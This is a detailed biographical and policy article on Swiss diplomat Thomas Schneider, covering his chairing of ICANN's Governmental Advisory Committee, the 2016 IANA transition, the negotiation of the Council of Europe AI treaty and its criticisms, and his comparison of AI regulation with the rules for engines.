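# Thomas Schneider of OFCOM: Career in International Digital Governance and Views on AI Regulation

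## Schneider's offices and his work in internet governance

Thomas Schneider is a Swiss ambassador and a vice-director of the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German), a government agency unrelated to the British regulator Ofcom. Since 2003 he has represented Switzerland in international bodies that debate how to run the internet and, more recently, how to govern artificial intelligence. Between 2014 and 2017 he chaired the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which governments advise ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. He later chaired the Council of Europe committee that negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union.

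The *Organisation chart* (2025) of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) lists main divisions for radio frequencies and equipment, telecoms and post, and the media. Schneider works in International Relations, a separate service alongside them. A communications office most likely leads Swiss AI diplomacy because its staff were already taking part in the related international discussions. When Schneider joined in 2003, his job was to coordinate Swiss positions for the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), according to an OFCOM notice (2017). That work expanded into internet governance, then human rights online, then AI, and many of the same officials and committees stayed involved.

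OFCOM shares responsibility for AI policy with the Federal Office of Justice. The Office of Justice is working out the details of planned Swiss legislation, while OFCOM coordinates non-binding measures such as industry codes of conduct, as Schneider explained in SATW's *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences. Fabiola Gianotti, rather than Schneider, leads the preparations for the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027. The Swiss cabinet gave the task to Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat bestimmt Delegierte für Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

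### Personal views and government positions

A civil servant who heads a delegation normally defends a position the government has set beforehand, whether or not he would have chosen it himself. A speech by Schneider is therefore good evidence of Swiss policy but much weaker evidence of his private beliefs. The two may well coincide, and an official of his seniority probably helps to write the position.

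In his address to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Schneider spoke almost entirely as a representative of the Swiss government. Switzerland was to host the next summit, and it is mostly what he means by "we" in Digital Watch's transcript, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He promised to bring "all stakeholders" together. Five months later Albert Rösti, the minister for the environment and communications, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance, in which companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part in making policy alongside governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Since the minister and his ambassador both take this position, it is government policy, whether or not it is also Schneider's own view.

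In the SATW interview, Schneider gave the government's goals for the summit and for regulation. He also argued that lawmaking has become too slow for technology, and that democracies need new ways, possibly with the help of AI, to represent a changing population, even across national borders. This argument looks like his own opinion, because it goes further than the regulatory plans he had just described, but he did not label it as such. His OFCOM colleague Jorge Cancio did label a view as his own in a mailing-list message about ICANN, *On Stress Test 18*, where he wrote "Personally I feel" (Cancio, 2015).

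Chairing a committee adds a further complication, because a chair's words may express neither a personal nor a national view. Under the *Operating Principles* of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), the chair normally takes part as chair and not as a country's representative, and the chair's country may send someone else to speak for it. Switzerland did so, and in ICANN's *GAC Operating Principles Review*, a transcript from June 2017, Schneider thanks "Switzerland" for a comment.

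### Offices and titles

In October 2014 Schneider was deputy head of International Affairs at OFCOM, according to a biography from the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group (2014). His department made him vice-director and head of International Relations from 1 April 2017. Biographies since then have called this same post "Director of International Affairs", "Director of International Relations" and, in the Swiss Economic Forum's *Thomas Schneider*, "Deputy Director and Head of the International Affairs Service".

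Two of these titles can mislead. Schneider directs a service within OFCOM, not OFCOM itself, whose director general on the April 2025 chart is Bernard Maissen. "Deputy director" is probably a loose translation, since the chart lists René Dönni Kuoni as deputy director general and Schneider as one of four vice-directors general. By then Schneider also shared the leadership of International Relations with Cancio. The most exact description is "vice-director of OFCOM and co-head of its International Relations service, with the title of ambassador".

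The following dates come mainly from three official biographies, all titled *Thomas Schneider*, from the Council of Europe (2018), the OECD (undated) and the Internet Governance Forum.

| Years | Body | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003–2005 | WSIS | Coordinator of Swiss activities at both summits |
| 2006–2011 | Council of Europe expert groups | Chair, first on human rights in the information society, then on new media |
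| From 2006 | UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development | Swiss representative |
| From 2009 | GAC | Swiss representative; vice-chair from 2013; chair 2014–2017 |
| From 2012 | EuroDIG Support Association | President |
| 2018–2021 | Council of Europe Steering Committee on Media and Information Society | Chair for two years, then vice-chair for two |
| 2019–2021 | Council of Europe preparatory committee on AI | Member of its bureau |
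| 2022–2024 | Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Chair during the treaty negotiations |
| During the treaty negotiations | OECD Committee for Digital Economy Policy | Vice-chair |

The biographies agree on offices and dates and are reliable enough for those. They are less reliable on achievements because organisations usually print what a speaker's own office sends them.

GAC members elected Schneider chair in October 2014, by 61 votes to 37 over Imad Hoballah of Lebanon. Murphy (2014), in *GAC elects Swiss rep as new chair*, called the secret ballot unprecedented. Schneider took over from the Canadian Heather Dryden that week. ICANNWiki's *Thomas Schneider* lists only his first formal term, from the first meeting of 2015 to the first meeting of 2017. Members re-elected him in October 2016, and he was still chair in June 2017.

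### How the GAC advises ICANN

ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) had 162 members in March 2016, nearly all of them governments. Its *Operating Principles* (2025) describe it as "not a decision making body". It sends advice to ICANN's Board through its chair but cannot force ICANN to act.

The committee drafts its advice at ICANN's regular meetings. Members discuss a subject, some submit text, and the whole committee then goes through a draft communiqué on screen, passage by passage, as it did in a June 2026 session (ICANN's *GAC Communique Drafting*, 2026). A passage becomes consensus advice if members generally agree and none formally objects, so a single government can block it.

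Before 2016, ICANN's bylaws required the Board to take any GAC advice on public policy duly into account. If the Board wanted to act against the advice, it had to give reasons and then try in good faith to find a mutually acceptable solution. Since the 2016 reform, the Board has had to seek such a solution only when the advice has full consensus, and it can reject that advice only with at least 60% of its votes, according to Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws*. It must still consider advice without full consensus and explain any refusal.

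If negotiation fails, the Board may still reject the GAC's advice, as it did in 2011 over .xxx, an internet domain for pornography. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* lists delay, repeated explanation and diplomatic friction among the consequences of doing so. The prospect of these can sway the Board before it votes.

### The transfer of oversight in 2016

That reform came out of the largest dispute of Schneider's time in the chair. ICANN maintains the central registries of domain names, numerical addresses and technical protocol numbers, tasks known as the IANA functions. It used to do this under a contract that gave the US government the final say. Strickling, the American official in charge, recalled in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Strickling at ICANN/GAC High Level Governmental Meeting* that Washington announced in March 2014 that it would give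 up this role. The US criteria for a successor arrangement ruled out control by one government or by an intergovernmental body, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *ICANN Marrakesh Meeting Reaches Milestone For IANA Transition* (2016).

With the contract gone, somebody else would have to hold ICANN's Board to account. A working group from across ICANN, called CCWG-Accountability, designed the Empowered Community, a mechanism through which five groups, including the GAC, could jointly challenge the Board. The working group also ran hypothetical "stress tests". Number 18, which proved contentious, considered what would happen if the GAC changed its rules, which it could do by a simple majority, and began adopting advice by majority vote instead of consensus. The Board would then have to negotiate over advice that many governments opposed, and would end up arbitrating between sovereign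 states. To prevent this, the group proposed writing the existing definition of consensus into the bylaws and limiting the Board's duty to negotiate to advice that met it.

The United States supported the change, but other governments saw it as an outside attempt to set the internal rules of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). On the eve of the Dublin meeting in October 2015, Intellectual Property Watch's *Governments' Role In Management Of Internet In Question At ICANN Meeting* (2015) compared the quarrel to earlier fights between North and South. At the end of that week, the *GAC Communiqué* (2015) insisted that any new framework "must preserve the current role of governments in ICANN". It listed considerations from both camps: advice should reflect consensus, but each committee should be free to define consensus for itself. It also noted an older recommendation that the Board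 should need a two-thirds majority to reject GAC advice. The GAC agreed only to keep working on stress test 18.

CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016) describes the bargaining over the next four months. Brazil proposed that each committee define its own consensus and that rejecting a committee's advice require more than two-thirds of the Board. Denmark and other European members responded by proposing a two-thirds threshold for rejecting advice that drew no objection and a simple majority for advice that only a very small minority opposed, but neither their proposal nor Brazil's was adopted.

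In February 2016 the working group settled on a 60% threshold and what participants called the "carve-out". Under the carve-out, the GAC could not vote when the rest of the community challenged a Board action based on the GAC's consensus advice. With all sixteen of the ICANN Board's voting directors present, 60% means ten votes and two-thirds means eleven. The dispute over the threshold was therefore about a single vote, and the carve-out was arguably the bigger concession.

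Sixteen governments dissented in *Minority Opinion*, a statement by the Argentine delegate, Cavalli (2016). They included France and Portugal as well as Brazil, Russia and Nigeria, so "North against South" describes the final split poorly.

ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) met in Marrakech in March 2016 to decide on its response. Murphy (2016), in *Governments still split on ICANN accountability plan, but will not block it*, described a tense series of meetings that ran late into the night. In its *GAC Communiqué* (2016), the committee supported eleven of the twelve recommendations, except for the carve-out contained in two of them. It reported "no consensus" on the carve-out or on the recommendation about its own advice. It added that some delegations could not endorse the package as a whole, but it had "no objection" to sending the proposal to the Board.

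That wording let governments that would never have endorsed the package agree not to block it. Within days, ICANN sent the plan to the US government, which reviewed it and let the contract expire at the end of September 2016.

According to his OECD biography, Schneider "negotiated the compromise among governments". He may have, but the *Minutes of Meeting* (2016) of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) show the response emerging from several sessions of the full committee that week and credit no one with the wording. The only initiative in the minutes that is clearly his was procedural. The GAC had previously drafted its communiqués behind closed doors, and Schneider proposed opening the drafting session to observers. No member objected.

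A GAC chair can decide who speaks and when, propose wording, and judge whether anyone still objects, but cannot outvote or overrule a government that does. The 60% threshold and the carve-out came from the working group, not the GAC. Schneider probably helped governments agree on wording within a deal whose main terms others had already set.

### WSIS, the IGF and the ITU

Schneider's other long-running work is at the United Nations, where three bodies with confusingly similar subjects have very different powers.

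The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency where member states negotiate binding treaties, for example on the use of radio frequencies. Companies and universities can join its technical work but have no vote on the treaties. WSIS was a UN summit held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments adopted its declarations, which are political commitments rather than law, and UN bodies have followed up on them ever since. The Tunis summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting that is open to governments, companies, engineers and campaigners but makes no binding decisions.

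Schneider's role was largest in WSIS. Under the state secretary Marc Furrer, he coordinated all Swiss activities for both parts of the summit, including Switzerland's hosting of the first. Since 2010 he has been responsible for the WSIS Forum, a yearly follow-up meeting in Geneva, on behalf of the host government. The UN General Assembly concluded its twenty-year review of WSIS in December 2025. That review was part of his job because he has ongoing responsibility for Swiss follow-up to the summit, but the biographies do not credit him with any particular part of its outcome.

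Schneider has sat since 2006 on the advisory group that prepares the IGF's programme. In 2017 he co-chaired that group and led the organising of the forum's twelfth annual meeting, held in Geneva that December, on behalf of the Swiss government. He also remained chair of the GAC for at least the first half of that year.

His ITU work is narrower and mostly concerns WSIS. According to his Council of Europe CV, he co-chaired a working group from 2006 to 2010 on how non-governmental participants could take part in the ITU's WSIS activities. The question is awkward for an agency made up of states, and he worked on it well before he turned to AI.

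He also helped to start smaller forums on the IGF model. EuroDIG, the European Dialogue on Internet Governance, began in 2008, and he has presided over its support association since it was founded in 2012. A Swiss version first met in Bern in May 2015.

### Working habits

Schneider has generally preferred building on existing forums to creating new ones. In New Delhi he said that Switzerland would "try not to reinvent the wheel", and he named the IGF, the OECD and conferences run by the ITU and UNESCO as places to build on. This approach also suits Switzerland, because the ITU and the WSIS Forum are in Geneva, and strengthening Geneva as a centre of international cooperation is one of the official aims he gave SATW for the 2027 summit. An ambassador with no personal opinion on the matter would have said much the same. Schneider has also helped to found two forums, so he has not been against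 new ones as such.

The other habit is including people who do not represent governments. His conduct as a chair is better evidence of this than his speeches, because a chair has some freedom that a delegate lacks. For example, he chose to open the drafting session in Marrakech. When he became GAC chair, he said in Domaining Africa's *Exclusive interview* that he wanted "a constructive atmosphere of mutual respect", but any new chair might say that.

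A smaller example is EuroDIG's *Regulating emerging technologies* (2022), a session on AI regulation that he moderated. He said he hoped to keep half the time for discussion with the audience, gave each of the three experts seven minutes, and interrupted the first, a law professor explaining the EU's draft AI Act, when the seven minutes were up. EuroDIG asks its moderators to involve the audience, so he was partly following its rules, though he had helped to set up the forum.

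## Chairing the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI treaty

The treaty, or AI Convention for short, covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves each government to work out the details in its own law. Schneider calls it the Vilnius Convention, after the city where it opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

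The preparatory committee on which Schneider had served studied from 2019 to 2021 whether such a treaty was worthwhile and what it might contain. The Council of Europe then set up the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) to negotiate the text by November 2023. The CAI elected Schneider as chair at its first meeting, in April 2022. The Council's 46 member states could vote, while eleven other states, including the US, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part without votes. Eunews (2024) also mentions observers from business, civil society and universities. The European Commission negotiated for the EU.

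Five days before negotiations were due to start on 21 September 2022, the Swiss cabinet approved instructions for Switzerland's delegation. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland's participation in negotiations on artificial intelligence* (2022), the delegation was to seek rules that addressed AI's harmful effects rather than the technology itself, left states "significant freedom", and suited like-minded countries outside Europe. The cabinet also wanted companies, campaigners and scientists involved. Another ambassador, Roger Dubach, led the delegation, so he, not Schneider, was responsible for arguing for these aims, although the delegation included officials from Schneider's office, OFCOM.

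### The closed drafting group

At the September meeting the United States proposed that only potential parties to the treaty should draft it, which would exclude companies and civil society. Accounts differ on whether the committee agreed. The International Chamber of Commerce, an observer for business, wrote in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that Canada and the UK spoke in favour but that the committee never formally approved the proposal, although the minutes recorded approval. The official report of the January 2023 meeting, the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), describes the decision as already made. That report cannot settle the question, because the committee's secretariat wrote it and critics blamed the secretariat for the disputed minutes.

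Six observer organisations wrote to Schneider before the January meeting, asking to join the drafting group or at least to watch it. Four member states' delegations supported closer observation. Schneider replied that the committee had already decided, so the question was whether voting members wished to revise the decision. If the ICC is right about September, this wrongly required the observers to overturn a rule that nobody had properly adopted. Still, the committee discussed the matter openly in January and upheld the closed group. By the ICC's account, the UK and the EU proposed keeping it and the other countries agreed.

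To make up for the exclusion, Schneider proposed a full meeting, open to observers, before and after every drafting session. Observers would receive the new text within days, with reasons for the changes, and could suggest wording. But by June 2023 the schedule had four or five drafting meetings and only one full meeting before adoption, according to the Euractiv article *EU's AI ambitions at risk*. Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), who later interviewed participants, reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) that observers had little time to comment and that confidentiality rules kept them from consulting their own members about the drafts.

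### From the first drafts to Vilnius

The EU was meanwhile writing its own AI law, the AI Act, and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Hoxtell recounts that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, and that serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. The committee missed its original deadline, and in December 2023 its draft still contained three rival versions of the article on the treaty's scope.

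The CAI finished the text in March 2024. In April the Council's Parliamentary Assembly backed it unanimously but regretted the unequal treatment of the public and private sectors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, and the US, the UK and the EU were among the ten signatories in Vilnius in September.

### What states must do

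Under most of the treaty's duties, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures". The word "maintain" means that a country whose existing laws are sufficient need not pass new ones. The Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the full wording. Governments must protect human dignity, equality and privacy where people develop or use AI, make someone accountable for harm, and require suitable transparency and oversight. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and have somewhere to complain.

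Some of the treaty's duties are weaker than others. A government must "ensure" accountability but need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. It is "called upon" to enable supervised test environments for new systems "as appropriate".

Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is and the context in which people will use the system. Governments must also consider whether to ban particular uses, but the treaty itself bans none. In February 2024, Schneider told ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, that the treaty would send a "clear signal" against practices ranging from amplified disinformation to mass surveillance. The adopted preamble opposes unlawful surveillance but imposes no duties.

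In the final months, negotiators dropped or weakened several provisions in the last public draft. The version in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had an article protecting whistleblowers and another on preserving health and, possibly, the environment. It would also have required governments to set up mechanisms for banning unacceptable uses, whereas the final text only requires them to assess the need. The whistleblower duty, the environmental wording and the ban mechanism were all in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed, so the negotiators were dropping proposals rather than going back on a settled deal.

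Much of the rest depends on national law, because each government applies the general principles in a way that fits its own legal system. Governments must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". The Council of Europe's official commentary describes the treaty as a framework for applying obligations that each party already has. Protection will therefore differ between countries, and a person in a country with few human rights commitments gains less. Hoxtell nevertheless expects judges to find the treaty useful when they apply older human rights law to AI.

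Governments must report on their progress within two years of joining and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined, will discuss problems and make recommendations. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026) points out that nobody has yet designed an independent check on whether governments comply. The conference will have to design it, so the governments under review will decide how strict the review is.

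### Private companies

Everyone accepted that the treaty should cover public authorities and companies working for them, but there was disagreement about all other companies. The EU and civil society preferred an "opt-out" proposal, under which the treaty would cover these companies by default, but a government could exempt them for a time. The US preferred an "opt-in" proposal, under which the treaty would cover them only if a government chose to include them.

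The adopted wording falls between the two, though closer to the American side.

| Version | Starting point for other companies | What a government may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-out | Treaty applies | Exempt them temporarily, with a review after some years |
| Opt-in, as the US proposed in 2023 | Treaty does not apply | Declare that it will apply, and how far |
| Adopted treaty, Article 3 | Government must "address risks and impacts" | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations, or take "other appropriate measures"; it must declare which |

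Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model won. This is partly right, because no government has to apply the treaty's principles directly to companies. But the adopted text does require every government to address the risks that companies create, and to declare its approach when it signs or ratifies. Under the American proposal of 2023, a government that made no declaration would have had no obligations regarding companies. Hoxtell credits the European Commission with securing the required declaration. It is unclear how much the phrase "other appropriate measures" requires, and a government could probably argue that fairly light rules are enough.

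The first declarations differ. Norway has committed to applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead.

US negotiators took this position because they had little authority to promise more. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. An opt-in also spared the US government the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. Industry groups lobbied for the same result, and in January 2024 they wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding standards for private industry.

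### National security

Governments need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. The adopted security exemption is looser than most of the earlier proposals. Three of the four versions in the December 2023 draft covered only "essential" security interests, and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The new wording is closer to an assumption than a condition, so a government that broke international law could at least argue that it kept its exemption.

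According to Hoxtell's interviewees, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without taking on substantial obligations. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and the US gave way.

### HUDERIA, the risk assessment method

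Article 16 requires governments to manage risk but does not give them a procedure. The Council of Europe worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, to develop a voluntary method for managing risk, called the Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment (HUDERIA).

In January 2023, David Leslie of the institute and the CAI's secretariat presented a draft with five elements. If a city wanted software to rank applicants for social housing, its officials would first examine the context, including who would use the ranking, on whom, and which rights it could affect. They would then consult the people affected, such as applicants and tenants' groups. Next they would assess possible harms, such as the software wrongly ranking disabled applicants lower, and then write a plan to prevent or reduce them. Finally, they would repeat the process whenever the software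 or its use changed, until the city retired the system.

Schneider's influence is more visible in HUDERIA's legal status than in any article of the treaty. He proposed negotiating HUDERIA separately and dividing the subject into three layers: a general duty in the treaty, a non-binding method to guide governments, and a practical model for applying it. The committee endorsed making the method a separate, non-binding document. Companies had worried that a mandatory method would conflict with the AI Act, and Slovakia warned that imposing one on the private sector might put countries off, according to the ICC.

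The CAI published HUDERIA in November 2024, and a training course in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries. Schneider had left the chair by then. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025) shows Mario Hernández-Ramos as chair in May 2025. Governments can use the method without signing the treaty. Because it is voluntary and flexible, two governments could follow it and still reach quite different standards.

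### Signatures and ratifications

A government that signs the treaty shows that it intends to join, and it is bound once it has ratified and the treaty is in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Five of the states are outside the Council of Europe: the US, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Switzerland signed in March 2025 but has not ratified.

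The treaty is not in force as of December 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026, and because it is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the day after that October count, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

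The negotiators loosened the rules on companies largely to bring the US in, but so far the US has only signed the treaty. Ratification would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and GPPi considers it highly unlikely under President Trump. GPPi also fears that other governments may follow the US in staying out.

### The complaints and Schneider's replies

Shortly before the last round of talks, Swissinfo asked in the headline of *AI regulation* whether Schneider was a "US stooge". It also called him the "Swiss chief negotiator", although he chaired the talks and Dubach led the Swiss delegation. The article contains the main complaints and most of Schneider's answers.

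One complaint was about the closed drafting group. Marc Rotenberg, head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, called the exclusion a "red flag". In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Rotenberg says he took part in both the preparatory committee and the CAI, so he knew the process well but also had a stake in it. He and two colleagues had argued in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that the committee was wrong to follow the precedent of the cybercrime treaty, which the Council had drafted largely as a matter for police and governments, rather than that of the updated data protection treaty, which civil society had helped to shape.

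Schneider answered that delegates "need an environment they feel comfortable in". Only then, he said, could they compromise and convince their governments that they had done everything possible. Officials gave Hoxtell a similar reason, adding that leaks had already complicated the talks. *EU's AI ambitions at risk* gives a less flattering explanation, that governments did not want the public to know their positions, especially as the US was trying to narrow the treaty. Both explanations can be true, since privacy helps delegates compromise and also saves governments from defending unpopular demands. Schneider was not opposed to observers on principle. He had proposed admitting them to the GAC's drafting session in 2016, and in both cases he went as far towards openness as the governments in the room would accept.

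Critics also complained that the committee had weakened the text to suit Washington. More than 90 organisations and prominent academics signed an open letter asking negotiators to cover companies fully and to reject blanket security exemptions. One signatory was AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions. Its director in Switzerland, Angela Müller, warned of a "free pass" for corporations in the group's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI*. Karsten Donnay, a political scientist at the University of Zurich who signed the letter, told Swissinfo: "We either include everyone or no one." Rotenberg argued that the greatest threat from AI comes from private companies. Canada, Japan and the UK took the traditional view that such treaties protect people against the state.

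Schneider replied that the Council had given him a global mandate, and that other countries would not sign a treaty written only for Europe. Swissinfo checked the committee's terms of reference and found a call for "a global view of the subject", but no instruction to collect as many signatures as possible, so his reply stretches the mandate somewhat. He would have done better to point to the EU's own preferences. The EU's 27 governments held more than half of the committee's votes and the US held none, yet Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. The AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway, so these governments lost little by accepting a weaker treaty. American pressure clearly affected the result, but it worked because the Europeans were willing to weaken the treaty to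 get an American signature.

Swissinfo quotes a Euractiv report in which unnamed sources said that Schneider, as chair, and the secretariat "were not neutral" and favoured the arguments of the US and other observer states. Schneider called this unfair: "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention." He said that as a moderator he was not allowed to give an opinion, and that when in doubt he put an amendment into the draft even if he was sure it would fail. Euractiv had also suggested that a diplomatic success would help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister then running for secretary general of the Council of Europe. Schneider said he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years.

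None of this testimony is strong. Readers cannot tell how many anonymous sources there were, which delegations they came from, or whether they had just lost an argument. Complaints from every side do not prove neutrality either, since a government that gets most of what it wants may still complain about the rest. The December 2023 draft fits Schneider's account a little better, because it sets out competing proposals side by side, including one that covered companies fully, but it does not show whose arguments he encouraged during the negotiations.

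The Swiss delegation, like the US, favoured the opt-in, which was consistent with its instructions to leave states plenty of freedom. This is evidence of Swiss policy but does not show that Schneider used his position as chair to promote it. His own views were probably similar, since Hoxtell quotes him as writing that AI governance "had to be binding yet flexible". He could have steered the talks towards this outcome, or simply been content with what the governments decided. A record of who proposed each change and how he handled it would help to show which, but the committee kept the drafting group's papers confidential.

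## The comparison of AI with engines

Between October 2023 and February 2026, Schneider compared AI with engines at at least six public events. He argues that no country has one law for all engines, and that nobody expects one. There are thousands of rules for cars, aircraft and factory machines, and for the people who build and use them. He wants the same for AI, with rules that depend on who uses it, where they use it and what effect it has. He calls this a context-based approach.

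### How the comparison developed

Schneider made the point about context before he compared AI with engines. At an event at the University of Zurich in November 2022, when an audience member asked about banning face recognition, he replied that the AI treaty should avoid naming particular applications where possible, because whether an application does good or harm depends largely on its context. Hospitals and police forces, for example, have different reasons for recognising faces or emotions. *Erste Erkenntnisse zu Transparenz, Diskriminierung und Manipulation* (Graf, Obrecht and Weiner, 2022) summarises the event without mentioning engines, although a summary could easily leave out a passing remark.

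OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks later. Schneider recalled in EuroDIG's *Innovation and ethical implication* (2024) that journalists and members of parliament then asked him what to do about AI and wanted "one law that will solve all the problems". He said those conversations made him notice how similarly people deal with successive disruptive technologies, and he gave engines as his example.

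The earliest recorded use of the comparison appears to be in the IGF session *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy*, which Schneider moderated in Kyoto on 8 October 2023. In his closing remarks he said that engines had replaced physical labour much as AI was about to replace cognitive labour, and that people had learned to deal with engines through "hundreds of norms, technical, legal and social". He added that traffic law had greatly reduced deaths in car accidents, but that after 200 years nobody had solved the problem of carbon emissions from engines. In the later versions he spoke of thousands of norms and left out the emissions.

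### Whether he would regulate the engine itself

ITU's *AI Governance Day* quotes Schneider as saying in 2024, "It's not the engine; it's the function of the engine." He added that a tool's effect is what matters. Of his versions of the comparison, this one comes closest to "regulate the use, not the technology", to which his view could easily be shortened.

His other statements are less absolute. His slides for a November 2024 talk in Luxembourg, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Schneider, 2024), list "Not regulate technology but its impact?" among the unsolved challenges of regulation, followed by "Yes, but how?" A month later, in IGF's *Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024), he said that there is no one regulation for the engine but thousands of legal norms. The live captions are garbled at this point, but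 he seems to have meant norms for engines as well as for vehicles, drivers and infrastructure. He also said that the risk "normally" does not come from the algorithm, which allows for exceptions.

Schneider states the comparison most clearly in the written text of his New Delhi address (Schneider, 2026, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). He writes that the thousands of norms regulate "not only the engines themselves" but also the machines and vehicles that engines drive. He left out this clause when he spoke. In Digital Watch's transcript, the norms "guide us in the use of these machines", but a few sentences later he mentions "regulating machines and engines". He was probably shortening his text rather than changing his mind.

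The slogan fits the Swiss business federation economiesuisse better than it fits Schneider. The federation argues that a good law governs how people live together rather than technology, that existing Swiss law already covers AI, and that Switzerland may need to adjust some laws but does not need an AI law as such. Schneider also starts from existing law, and in Luxembourg he asked what "delta" it leaves uncovered. But he expects the answer to include new technical standards for AI systems and new binding law.

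### The argument step by step

Put together from these versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Engines automated physical labour, and AI automates cognitive labour. People build both into many different products.
2. How useful or dangerous an engine or an AI system is depends mostly on the product, its users and the setting.
3. Societies have governed engines through thousands of technical, legal and social norms, with no single law or institution in charge.
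4. This has worked tolerably well, and AI is similar enough for it to work again.

He concludes that AI also needs many rules fitted to its many uses, and that no single law or institution will be enough.

Schneider argues openly for the first three steps but mostly assumes the fourth. His examples from Kyoto support different conclusions. Road deaths fell because governments could regulate cars separately from other engines, through speed limits, crash tests and driving licences. Carbon emissions are harder to control because they add up across cars, ships, power stations and everything else that burns fuel, so separate rules for each use can leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. If AI causes harm that builds up in this way, for example by gradually filling the internet with false information, the history of engines is a less encouraging precedent.

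He has also pointed out where the comparison fails. He told the Luxembourg audience that "AI-systems are not engines, data is not oil", because people can copy software and use it anywhere, and because AI systems change over time. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it in another country the same day, and an update can change its behaviour in every product at once. Schneider concludes that AI needs "new agile & differentiated approaches", so he does not think governments can simply copy the rules for engines.

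At EuroDIG, Schneider asked whether there was a UN agency for engines and answered no. The UN does, however, have agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and both set international rules for vehicles with engines. The precedent therefore counts against one world authority for all of AI, but it is compatible with strong international bodies for particular uses.

### The layers of rules

In the New Delhi text, Schneider names several kinds of rules, which a car can illustrate. Some apply to a component, such as limits on engine emissions. Others apply to the whole machine, including its brakes and lights. Drivers need a licence, and Schneider also mentions requirements for the people who develop machines. Other rules cover infrastructure, which for a car means roads, signs and traffic lights. Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, and at the 2024 IGF he noted that in aviation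 these differ for parts makers, airlines and ticket sellers. There are also rules to protect people affected by the machine, such as pedestrians.

Unwritten norms also apply. Schneider told EuroDIG that a Swiss driver in Italy who sees a very low speed limit before a bend wonders whether to obey it, while Italians take the sign to mean "drive a little slower" and go through much faster.

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Schneider. A company trains a general-purpose model, meaning one that other firms can build into many products. One customer uses it in a hospital tool that suggests diagnoses, another in a filter that ranks job applicants, and a third in a chatbot for the public. Rules at each layer might look like this:

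| Layer | Hospital tool | Hiring filter | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component | Developer tests the model, documents its weaknesses and keeps it secure | Same model, same duties | Same model, same duties |
| Machine | Regulator checks the quality of its suggestions before sale | Vendor tests whether it ranks equally qualified women lower | Company tells users that it is a machine and adds protections for children |
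| Operator | Doctors learn when to distrust it | Recruiters can overrule it | Users need no training, so most duties fall on the company |
| Infrastructure | Hospital protects patient records and has a backup if the tool fails | Job portals limit the data they pass on | Data centres and app stores meet security rules |
| Liability | Hospital, toolmaker or model developer pays, depending on who caused the error | Employer answers for discrimination and may reclaim costs from the vendor | Company answers for some harmful advice |
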